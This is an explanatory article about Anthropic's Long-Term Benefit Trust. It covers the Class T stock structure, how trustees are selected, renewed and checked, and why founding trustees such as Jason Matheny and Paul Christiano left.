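# How trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are chosen, why they leave, and how independent they are

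## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and why does it matter who sits on it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that elects and removes a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic launched it in September 2023. It has seats for five trustees, whom Anthropic calls "financially disinterested" because they have no equity or profit share in the company. Trustees do not manage the company or sit on its board, so their power comes from choosing the directors who oversee its managers.

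Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. At that price, all outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The investors who bought shares in the sale have no vote on the directors whom the Trust elects.

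### Whom a board answers to

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive and oversees the leadership team, which hires and manages everyone else. Directors answer to stockholders in several ways, which Anthropic listed when it announced the Trust in 2023. Stockholders elect and can remove directors, and only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by holding out for better terms, but the general public has no contract with the company to bargain over. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, can harm people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an externality, and use the same word for benefits that spill over to outsiders.

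Anthropic justifies its unusual structure by the size of the externalities it expects from AI. It expects them to be larger than any before, from gains in human health to "fundamental threats to humanity", and argues that laws and social norms have not caught up. On this view, the larger the externalities, the less the public can rely on a board that answers only to stockholders. Anthropic wrote that safety and profit do not conflict in most daily decisions, and it wanted the Trust for extreme events in which they might.

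Part of the remedy is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Directors of such a company balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with a public purpose set out in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 the company presented this balancing mainly as something the law allows directors to do, for example when they decide whether to release an AI system. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, describes the balancing as a legal requirement.

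Under either wording, the public gets no vote. A board could lawfully hold back a profitable model for safety's sake, but stockholders who disliked the decision could elect a different board. Anthropic cited this gap as its reason for going further than the legal form.

### Class T stock

The Trust partly closes the gap by being a stockholder itself. A company can issue several classes of stock with different rights, and Anthropic created one, Class T, that only the Trust holds. Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. According to the prospectus, it carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally and no economic rights, meaning no claim on the company's profits or assets. At the start it did carry a very small financial claim, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement,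 described in a footnote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That claim had gone by 2026.

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote on who sits on the board and part of the profits. Class T stock gives trustees only the vote, so they lose no money by choosing a cautious director. This may not be enough to make them independent, since things other than money can also sway people.

The Trust is legally a "purpose trust". Most trusts exist for named people, such as the children of whoever set them up, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust exists to achieve an aim, so somebody else has to be able to enforce it. This Trust's aim mirrors the company's own, which is to combine the pursuit of profit with the public benefit mission and the interests of those whom Anthropic's conduct affects. Morley and colleagues report that the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets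 the trustees' powers and duties, lets the company enforce the Trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention no such right for members of the public, in whose interest the Trust is supposed to act.

### From committee to board majority

In 2021, the year it was founded, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, its first large round of outside investment. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for candidates and reworked the legal structure with academic and law-firm advisers, who also searched it for weaknesses. When its Series C round closed, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave investors in that round and later ones a board seat of their own. In September 2023, it announced the reworked structure as the Long-Term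 Benefit Trust, with five initial trustees.

The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The company said it phased in this power because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because it thought a young company works best with few parties to consult, while outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

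The Trust gained its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In a comment on an online forum, Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." By his calculation the four years would have ended in September 2027, so by Anthropic's count the Trust reached its majority about seventeen months early. The board has grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them.

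### What trustees can and cannot do

The trustees' one direct power over the company is to elect and remove directors. Their other powers concern information and advice. Anthropic must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but neither the 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' account describes a right to block those actions. Trustees may also request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, although the company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic expects its board to draw on the trustees' knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security, and the Trust's own documents require the trustees to consult the company on certain key matters.

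The trustees cannot run Anthropic. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They influence him through the board.

Suppose the trustees came to believe that Anthropic was about to release a model without testing it properly. They could ask for the test results, and might get them, but they could not order the company to stop. They could also raise their concerns with the directors, two of whom, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on a board committee for safety and risk. If the directors sided with management, the trustees could replace the four whom the Trust elects, and the new majority could then overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one.

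This is a slow way to settle a dispute over a single launch, but it is better suited to a long disagreement about where the company is heading, as Anthropic seems to have intended. In 2023 the company said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It said the Trust should be concerned with, for example, whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by states, even when they are tempted to be first to market. If the Trust has an effect, much of it would come from directors knowing who can remove them, which would be hard for outsiders to observe.

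### The founders' share and the stockholders' override

The Trust is one of two bodies with special votes. Just before the share sale closed, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on all matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Holders of ordinary Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. According to Financial Express, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. The Trust therefore fills four board seats and the founders control the other three, two of which belong to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the board's chair.

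| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
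| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Under Nasdaq's rules this concentration of votes makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which frees it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses this exemption in at least one way, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by KSL. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which Nasdaq otherwise expects independent directors to fill.

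The founders' share begins to lapse once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. These accounts describe no such trigger for the Trust's stock, so its relative weight should grow as founders leave.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders, however, can change the Trust and its powers over the trustees' objection. Most amendments need the trustees' agreement, together with that of the stockholders or, before the Trust gained its board majority, the directors. Anthropic calls the supermajority provision a "failsafe" and says it was included because nobody gets a new structure right at the first attempt. The required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows, though neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' post gives the figure. In June 2026, Fortune (2026)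 discussed the provision under the label "kill switch" in its report on a paper comparing Anthropic with its rival OpenAI. The paper nonetheless judged Anthropic's structure the better of the two.

In 2023 the override looked like a protection for outside investors, but since the listing the founders probably matter more to it than investors do. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. This is one reader's interpretation of a long legal document, but if it is correct, the founders and employees could agree to remove the Trust's check on their own company. They would have to do it openly, in a stockholder vote at a public company,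 which might deter them somewhat. Anthropic has also provided that if someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

As long as nobody uses the override, five trustees choose most of the board of Anthropic, a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They must ensure that it "responsibly balances" profit with the public good, but that phrase doesn't specify how much revenue a given reduction in risk is worth, or how much risk is too much. Two conscientious trustees could read it differently and prefer quite different directors. Public investors have no say in who the trustees are. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have elected their own successors.

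## How are trustees chosen, renewed and removed?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, before the Trust had elected any directors. According to Anthropic, the selection followed a year of searching and interviewing. The board wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits and where the technology was heading.

Anthropic's board appointed the first trustees. It was the obvious choice, but this meant that the company picked its own first overseers. Every later trustee was chosen by those trustees or their successors.

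### Consultation and election

Sitting trustees now elect new ones. Before they vote, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and take their views into account. Morley and colleagues present this duty as one of the things that make the trustees accountable, but they describe no veto, so the trustees could elect someone the company had advised against.

Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcements of the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer.

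Dario Amodei, the chief executive, advises on the choice of trustees, who elect a majority of the board that can dismiss him. The directors' role as advisers is odder still, because the trustees elect up to four of the seven.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the consultation matters because, unlike a veto, it may leave no trace. If Amodei disliked a candidate, the trustees could still appoint them. But they rely on the company for information about its models, and their new colleague would start on bad terms with it. The trustees might sensibly drop the candidate in private before any vote.

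### The hospital comparison

Morley and colleagues compare this method to how "a hospital or other commercial nonprofit" appoints its directors. A nonprofit hospital sells its services but has no owners, so it has no stockholders to elect a board. The directors commonly fill vacancies themselves. Such a board is called self-perpetuating, and many American charities, foundations and private universities have one.

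For generations, institutions have had trustees who choose their fellow trustees. But a hospital's directors elect one another because the hospital has no owners who could do it. Anthropic has many owners, and it let the trustees choose their successors partly to limit those owners' influence. Hospital directors also run the hospital, whereas Anthropic's trustees only choose the people who oversee its managers.

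A state's attorney general can also go to court on the public's behalf if a charity's directors misuse its assets. The Trust is unlikely to be a charity because its purpose includes the pursuit of profit, and Morley and colleagues mention no public official among those who can enforce it.

### One-year terms

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers say the terms are short so that trustees' peers re-evaluate them frequently. A trustee who stops preparing for meetings, or takes a job that fits poorly with the role, can leave at the end of the year without anyone having to prove misconduct. Short terms also make the post easier to accept for people with demanding jobs elsewhere, though the lawyers do not give that as a reason.

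Institutions that want independent members often give them long terms instead. A full term for a governor of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, is fourteen years, on the theory that people who don't need reappointment soon are freer to displease whoever appoints them. The Trust's short terms would be a much greater threat to independence if the company decided on renewals. Because the other trustees decide, a trustee who annoys the chief executive can stay for as long as they are content.

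A trustee who annoys the other trustees is at greater risk of losing the seat. If one of the five came to think that the rest had grown too comfortable with Anthropic's management, the other four could remove that trustee just by letting the term run out. Frequent re-evaluation could therefore weed out a dissenting trustee as well as a negligent one, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

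Once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Trustees, who serve one-year terms, would then elect directors for three years, although Class T stock also carries the right to remove directors.

### What the Trust Agreement adds

For three years, outsiders had to work from summaries of these rules. On 7 October 2026, a pseudonymous forum contributor, loops (2026), pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust Agreement was not public and might contain further rules on selecting trustees. Having read the company's charter as amended that September, loops found no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust, which suggested that the override was in the Trust's own documents. loops called on Anthropic to publish them.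 Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its provisions as undisclosed.

Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so the Trust Agreement appears to have been public since 26 October 2026. Readers who want the exact rules need that text, because the two fullest descriptions of the Trust, Anthropic's announcement and its lawyers' post, omit most of the details that would decide a contested election.

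| Matter | What Anthropic or its lawyers have described | What the 2023 descriptions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | No financial stake in Anthropic; expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise across the group | Whether former employees, or people who work for investors, may serve |
| Vote | Sitting trustees elect new ones after consulting the company | The majority needed; whether trustees vote on their own renewal |
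| Term | One year, with re-evaluation by peers | Any limit on the number of terms |
| Removal | No procedure beyond the end of the term | Whether trustees can dismiss a colleague mid-term, and on what grounds |
| Unfilled seats | Five seats | Any deadline for filling them; the fewest trustees who can act |
| Conflicts of interest | No equity in the company | Rules on disclosure, recusal and outside jobs |

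The eligibility wording in the prospectus is much the same as in the 2023 announcement. On the cover, Anthropic describes a body "intended to operate" with financially disinterested trustees and lists the same four fields of expertise. The list describes the group as a whole and does not appear to reserve a seat for any field, so trustees could replace a departing AI safety researcher with another public policy expert and still claim to fit the description. The number of trustees is also stated as an intention. The amended prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, provides for a trust "intended to have" five.

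The size of the majority matters more when there are fewer trustees. If a simple majority of sitting trustees is enough, electing a newcomer takes three votes when all five seats are full but only two when three trustees remain. Four trustees could split evenly. According to loops, the company's charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie on the company's board if he had no conflict of interest. Neither description from 2023 mentions a similar tie-breaking vote for the Trust.

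loops also noticed that the charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" involving the Trust, and wondered whether it bound the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. This was a guess. Young companies often sign such contracts to settle which investors fill which board seats, and the contracts usually end when the shares are listed. Rijo's inventory includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement but nothing under that title. The question is still a fair one, since it would matter less who the trustees were if a contract had already settled their votes.

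### Who can enforce the agreement

Delaware's purpose trust law (section 3556 of title 12 of the state code) lets the Trust Agreement name who can enforce it. The agreement names the company and stockholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. They would do so by asking a court to hold the trustees to the agreement and to the Trust's purpose. The Trust also has an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution, which is not one of the five voting trustees. Its narrow powers exist to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

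*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the listing, drew attention to this clause because it lets the company and stockholders, rather than the trustees, enforce the trust. The writer admitted, "I don't know what this means." The clause is probably less alarming than it looks, because trustees can hardly enforce a trust against themselves, and their duties would mean little if nobody could enforce them. There is more reason to criticize the choice of the company and stockholders as enforcers.

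Anthropic itself is now awkwardly placed to enforce the agreement. A company normally sues when its board decides to, and since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. Directors would have to sue the people who elected them and could remove them. Stockholders are more likely to enforce the agreement, if anyone ever does.

Morley and colleagues don't say how large a stake stockholders need in order to sue, or how long they must have held it. People who bought shares in the November 2026 offering cannot have held them for long, so the likelier plaintiffs are holders of large, old stakes. By Financial Express's figures, the seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, including some stock options. That is roughly an eighth of the company, based on a share count inferred from its value at the offering price. Amazon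 and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also own stakes. thezvi notes that their Class N shares have no vote, but the lawyers' test concerns equity, so this may not rule them out.

All these holders would have reason to complain if the trustees neglected profit. Some, especially the founders, might also complain if the trustees neglected safety, but these holders' wealth depends on the company, and the founders also run it.

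The trustees cannot rewrite the rules by themselves. Now that they elect a majority of the board, they need the stockholders' agreement for a major amendment. The directors' agreement is no longer enough, presumably because the trustees would be asking people they had picked. Trustees who wanted to give themselves ten-year terms, for instance, would probably have to win a stockholder vote. Stockholders could presumably use the supermajority override to change how trustees are chosen even if all five trustees objected.

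### The argument over self-selection

The case for letting trustees choose their successors rests largely on the flaws of the alternatives. If stockholders elected the trustees, the Trust would answer to the same people as an ordinary board and would have little point. If management appointed them, the chief executive would be choosing his own overseers. Government appointment would give the public some say, but would also give whichever party held power a role in running an AI company. Self-selection avoids all three problems. It also prevents anyone from taking over the Trust by buying shares, unless they assemble the supermajority. When Anthropic (2026) announced that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined, it described the trustees as "independent of the company's management and investors".

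Sitting trustees also know what the work involves. They have seen what information the company gives them and how board candidates behave in interviews, and they can judge what expertise the group lacks. An outside electorate would know little of this.

The main objection is that no outsider can vote the trustees out on behalf of humanity, which the Trust is supposed to benefit, and it is hard to see how anyone would organise a public vote. A group that chooses its own members also tends to pick people it already knows and trusts, or people with similar careers, even when everyone acts in good faith. Five people drawing up a list of candidates will begin with names they recognise, and after several rounds some kinds of disagreement may have disappeared from the group without anyone noticing.

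The drift may not lead back to the sort of people the board picked in 2023. After reading the prospectus, thezvi thought the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If so, trustees might be choosing generally distinguished people over people with strong, specific views about the technology. Such people could be better at spotting a badly run company than a dangerous model.

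The duty to consult makes this objection harder to answer. According to the lawyers' account, Anthropic's directors and chief executive are the only people outside the Trust whom the trustees must consult about candidates. Self-selection was supposed to insulate the trustees from both investors and management, but it seems to insulate them better from investors. If stockholders found the trustees too cautious, a large enough supermajority could change the rules or the Trust itself. The public would have to rely on the stockholders to act if it found the trustees too lax.

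If the trustees also had to consult someone outside the company, such as a scientific academy, they would lose little independence, because they would still cast the votes. They would get at least one set of suggested candidates and objections that did not come from the company.

### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, published its own rules much earlier. Its Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who proposed the idea to Facebook, later worked on the design of Anthropic's Trust, as Morley and colleagues note. In 2019 Facebook set up a Delaware trust as an intermediary between itself and the panel, with an initial commitment of $130 million. The trust pays for the panel, so Facebook cannot simply cut off funding when it dislikes a ruling.

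Under the panel's charter, Facebook chose the co-chairs. Facebook and the co-chairs then chose the other initial members. After that, a committee of the panel was to pick candidates, and the trustees were to formally appoint them. Members serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

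In both designs, the company makes the first choices and insiders then take over selection. The Oversight Board splits the work between one body that proposes members and another that appoints them, while Anthropic's trustees do both. Oversight Board members are also explicitly protected when they make unpopular decisions. Neither of the 2023 descriptions of Anthropic's Trust mentions such protection for a trustee who casts an unpopular vote on a director.

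That protection carries less risk when the body has less power. The panel's rulings bind Meta on individual posts, but its broader policy recommendations are only advice, and it has no say in who sits on Meta's board. An Anthropic trustee who acted badly could help replace the company's leadership. That risk is a reasonable argument for one-year terms, but a weak one for keeping the trust agreement private for three years. Facebook published its trust agreement before the panel took its first cases in 2020.

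## Who were the founding trustees, and why did four of them leave?

All five founding trustees were leading other organisations when Anthropic named them in September 2023. Four have since left, and only Neil Buddy Shah, who has chaired the Trust from the start, still serves.

| Trustee | Post in September 2023 | Left the Trust | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
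| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | April 2024 | New job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | January 2026 | None |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | January 2026 | None |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving | |

### The five and their work

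Matheny ran RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government on defence and many other subjects. It had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. He took charge in July 2022. Before that he led White House policy on technology and national security, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a summary supplied to Congress. He had also founded a centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University and directed IARPA, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies.

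Christiano was the only one of the five who did technical research on AI. He worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, became a standard step in training chatbots. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical work, and started a project to test advanced models independently of the companies that build them. That project now belongs to METR, a separate research organisation.

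The other three ran charities. Bahl's Evidence Action delivers low-cost health programmes in Africa and Asia, such as deworming pills for schoolchildren and chlorine for drinking water. Shah's organisation helps governments in poorer countries buy medicines at lower prices and run their health services. Robinson was running Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. He later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and kept his seat on the Trust.

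In May 2024, TIME reported that Anthropic's executives had picked the five founding trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Anthropic says its board chose them. Both accounts could be true, since Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and board members. Morley and colleagues called the trustees "a group of experts in AI and ethics", though only one was an AI researcher. The others were a national security official and three charity executives.

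### Matheny and RAND's work on AI policy

Matheny left in December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced the Trust. Anthropic later said he had stepped down to prevent any conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. He had not changed jobs, and the board knew he led RAND when it chose him.

RAND's influence on AI policy had recently become much more visible, however. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set federal policy on AI. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry, to develop guidelines for AI safety. These rules were aimed at companies such as Anthropic.

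People disagree about how much of the order RAND wrote. One of the more detailed accounts comes from a hostile source, Ted Cruz. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz, its senior Republican, demanded documents from Matheny about RAND's role. Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. He also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help, and that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

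In his letter, Cruz describes the executive order largely as a scheme to control speech, and he relies on press reports for his account of how it was drafted. The match with the six recommendations is weak evidence by itself, because many researchers were asking for safety reports and testing standards in 2023. But RAND did not deny that it had helped. So RAND's chief executive sat on a body that would soon choose directors of an AI company while his staff advised the government on rules for such companies.

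The conflict could have led RAND to favour rules that suited Anthropic, such as reporting duties that a rich company can meet more easily than a small rival. Matheny might also have let confidential information he learned as a trustee influence RAND's advice. Cruz hints at the first possibility. He offers no evidence that Matheny's seat on the Trust changed anything RAND wrote, though outsiders had no way to rule it out.

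Biden signed the order about six weeks after Anthropic announced the Trust, while Matheny was still a trustee. Matheny's resignation therefore makes more sense as a precaution about the work that followed than as a way to avoid a conflict over the order itself. NIST now had to carry out its part of the order, and in December the House science committee sent a letter raising concerns about how research from groups such as RAND might influence the agency, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). Politico reported on RAND's drafting the same month. Matheny may have decided to leave before the letter and the Politico report, and Anthropic's explanation mentions neither.

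RAND also had new money for policy work. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Part of it went to a fund for research to inform policymakers about emerging technology. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift for Open Philanthropy, was a director of Anthropic until May 2024.

Matheny's resignation attracted little notice. TIME's May 2024 article mentioned Christiano's departure and empty seat, but not Matheny's. In his letter, written nine months after Matheny left, Cruz still called him "one of five members" of the Trust and treated the seat as evidence of RAND's ties to AI companies. A company profile by The Information, last updated in May 2026, still listed him. If Matheny left partly to protect RAND from accusations of bias, the lack of publicity made his resignation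 less effective.

### Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

Christiano, the second trustee to leave, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. Biden had ordered the institute's creation partly to handle the Commerce Department's duties under the executive order that RAND had helped with, so that order led indirectly to Christiano's departure.

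The department appointed Christiano to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, focusing on capabilities that could threaten national security. He would also advise on how to conduct them and how to make models safer and more secure. The appointment drew some attention because of his views on AI risk. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) described him as a "doomer" who had once said there was a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom.

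Christiano told TIME by email that he had resigned from the Trust before taking the government post. His conflict would have been more direct than Matheny's, since he would have been testing the products of a company whose directors he helped choose.

On 29 August 2024, about four months after he started, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

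NIST's announcement does not mention Christiano, the Commerce Department's release about his appointment does not mention the Trust, and neither mentions a recusal. Under federal ethics rules, an official who served an organisation as a trustee within the past year should generally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part. The August agreements fell within that year, although lawyers could argue over whether service on the Trust counts as service to Anthropic. Agencies don't have to announce such decisions, so Christiano may have stepped aside, or received permission to take part, without the public knowing.

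In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He also joined the foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. That probably gives him a more direct say over safety there than he had as a trustee at Anthropic.

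### What the Trust lost with its alignment researcher

Anthropic had promised to share the results of its safety evaluations with the trustees, along with a quarterly report on whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Christiano had started an organisation that ran such evaluations. After he left, none of the remaining trustees had a background in testing AI models.

The value of a reassuring test result depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose Anthropic reported that a new model could not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The model might lack the ability, or the testers might have missed it because they did not retrain the model or give it the right tools. Someone who has run these tests would know to ask what the testers attempted. A charity executive could learn to ask the same question but would need help judging the answer, and the easiest place to get that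 help was Anthropic. The trustees also had the right to request resources, which they could have used to look for an outside adviser.

His departure also came just before the Trust used its main power for the first time. In late May 2024, Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, to the board. By then, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees left. In the announcement, the company praised Kreps's experience in building and scaling technology businesses and said Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking on AI governance. In about six months, the Trust and the board had lost three people with experience of AI research or policy.

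Christiano might not have changed that choice had he stayed. He would have had one vote among several, the search for a director probably began while he was still a trustee, and he might have agreed that a young company needed a director who had built a large business. But he was the trustee best placed to ask candidates what they would do if a model failed a safety test, and to tell whether they understood the problem.

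The public may have gained something from his move, because at the institute he could help test OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, for a government with no stake in either company's success. But he could no longer help replace Anthropic's directors if they ignored the results.

### Is resignation a good way to resolve a conflict?

Christiano had little choice but to leave, because the public could hardly have trusted a government tester who also sat on a body overseeing one of the companies being tested. Matheny might have stayed and recused himself from particular decisions, as company directors often do when, for example, the board discusses a contract with a supplier whose shares they own. But the Trust's main job is to elect directors, who will deal with regulation along with everything else, so it is hard to say which votes he, as head of RAND, should have skipped.

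Resigning from the Trust was simpler for Matheny than having RAND hand its AI policy work to someone else, because he was RAND's chief executive and personally controlled a large gift that paid for some of its work on technology. Outsiders can also verify a resignation if someone announces it, but they can't see whether a trustee kept quiet in a meeting.

But this remedy tends to remove the trustees who know most about AI. Governments, think tanks and rival companies all want their help, so they are more likely to have conflicts of interest than someone who runs a deworming programme. If every conflicted trustee leaves, those who remain will have fewer conflicts partly because they have less to do with AI. Two departures are too few to establish a pattern, but they reduced the Trust from five members to three, all charity executives, and it did not gain a new member until 2025.

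The trustees also don't appear to have ruled out think tank leaders after Matheny's case. Their next choice was Richard Fontaine, whom Anthropic introduced as the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that works on security policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined, and had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. RAND's conflict of interest may have been worse than those of the other two think tanks because RAND was involved in drafting a federal order. Still, a think tank's interest in AI rules can grow quickly, as RAND's did within weeks of the Trust's announcement.

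Resigning also does not remove the loyalties and friendships that a trustee takes to a new job, and it solves nothing when that job is at Anthropic, as Cuéllar's later was.

### The end of Bahl's and Robinson's terms

Bahl and Robinson stayed for more than two years after the Trust's launch. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January 2026 that both had "concluded their terms", in the post that introduced Cuéllar. Neither the post nor a report on the announcement in the trade publication CIOL gave a reason.

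On leaving, Bahl praised "the seriousness with which Anthropic's leadership approaches questions of safety and societal benefit". Robinson said he admired the commitment of the company's leaders and trustees to safety, which he thought had endured as Anthropic grew. He was glad the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Shah thanked Bahl and Robinson for helping to build the Trust "from the ground up", including by appointing Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board. Daniela Amodei said the Trust would not be where it was without them.

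These statements are weak evidence about why they left, because Anthropic published them in its own announcement, where a departing trustee would be unlikely to air a grievance. They show that two people who had spent years overseeing Anthropic's leaders were willing to vouch for them publicly. Their support may reflect what they saw from the inside, or they may have grown comfortable with the people they were supposed to check.

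Neither Bahl nor Robinson appears to have left for a new job. The announcement identified Bahl as the head of Evidence Action, as she had been in 2023, and Robinson as the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The simplest explanation is that their one-year terms ended and they or their colleagues decided against another. The dates don't confirm this. Terms counted from the September 2023 announcement would have ended in September, but the trustees may have taken office on another date.

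Cuéllar could have taken the Trust's empty fifth seat, so the two trustees did not have to leave to make room for him. Shah's comments suggest that the trustees wanted different expertise by then. He said the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in geopolitical competition, and he praised Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs. That would explain why they chose Cuéllar, but not why two experienced trustees left at the same time. After that, the only trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar.

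## Who has joined since 2025, and how has the mix of backgrounds changed?

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the trustees elected four new members: a national security specialist, a lawyer, an economist and a physicist. Three of the four still serve, alongside Shah. None has made a career in AI research, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields trustees should know.

### Richard Fontaine, June 2025

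The Trust had only three members for more than a year before Fontaine joined. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. According to Anthropic, he had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon.

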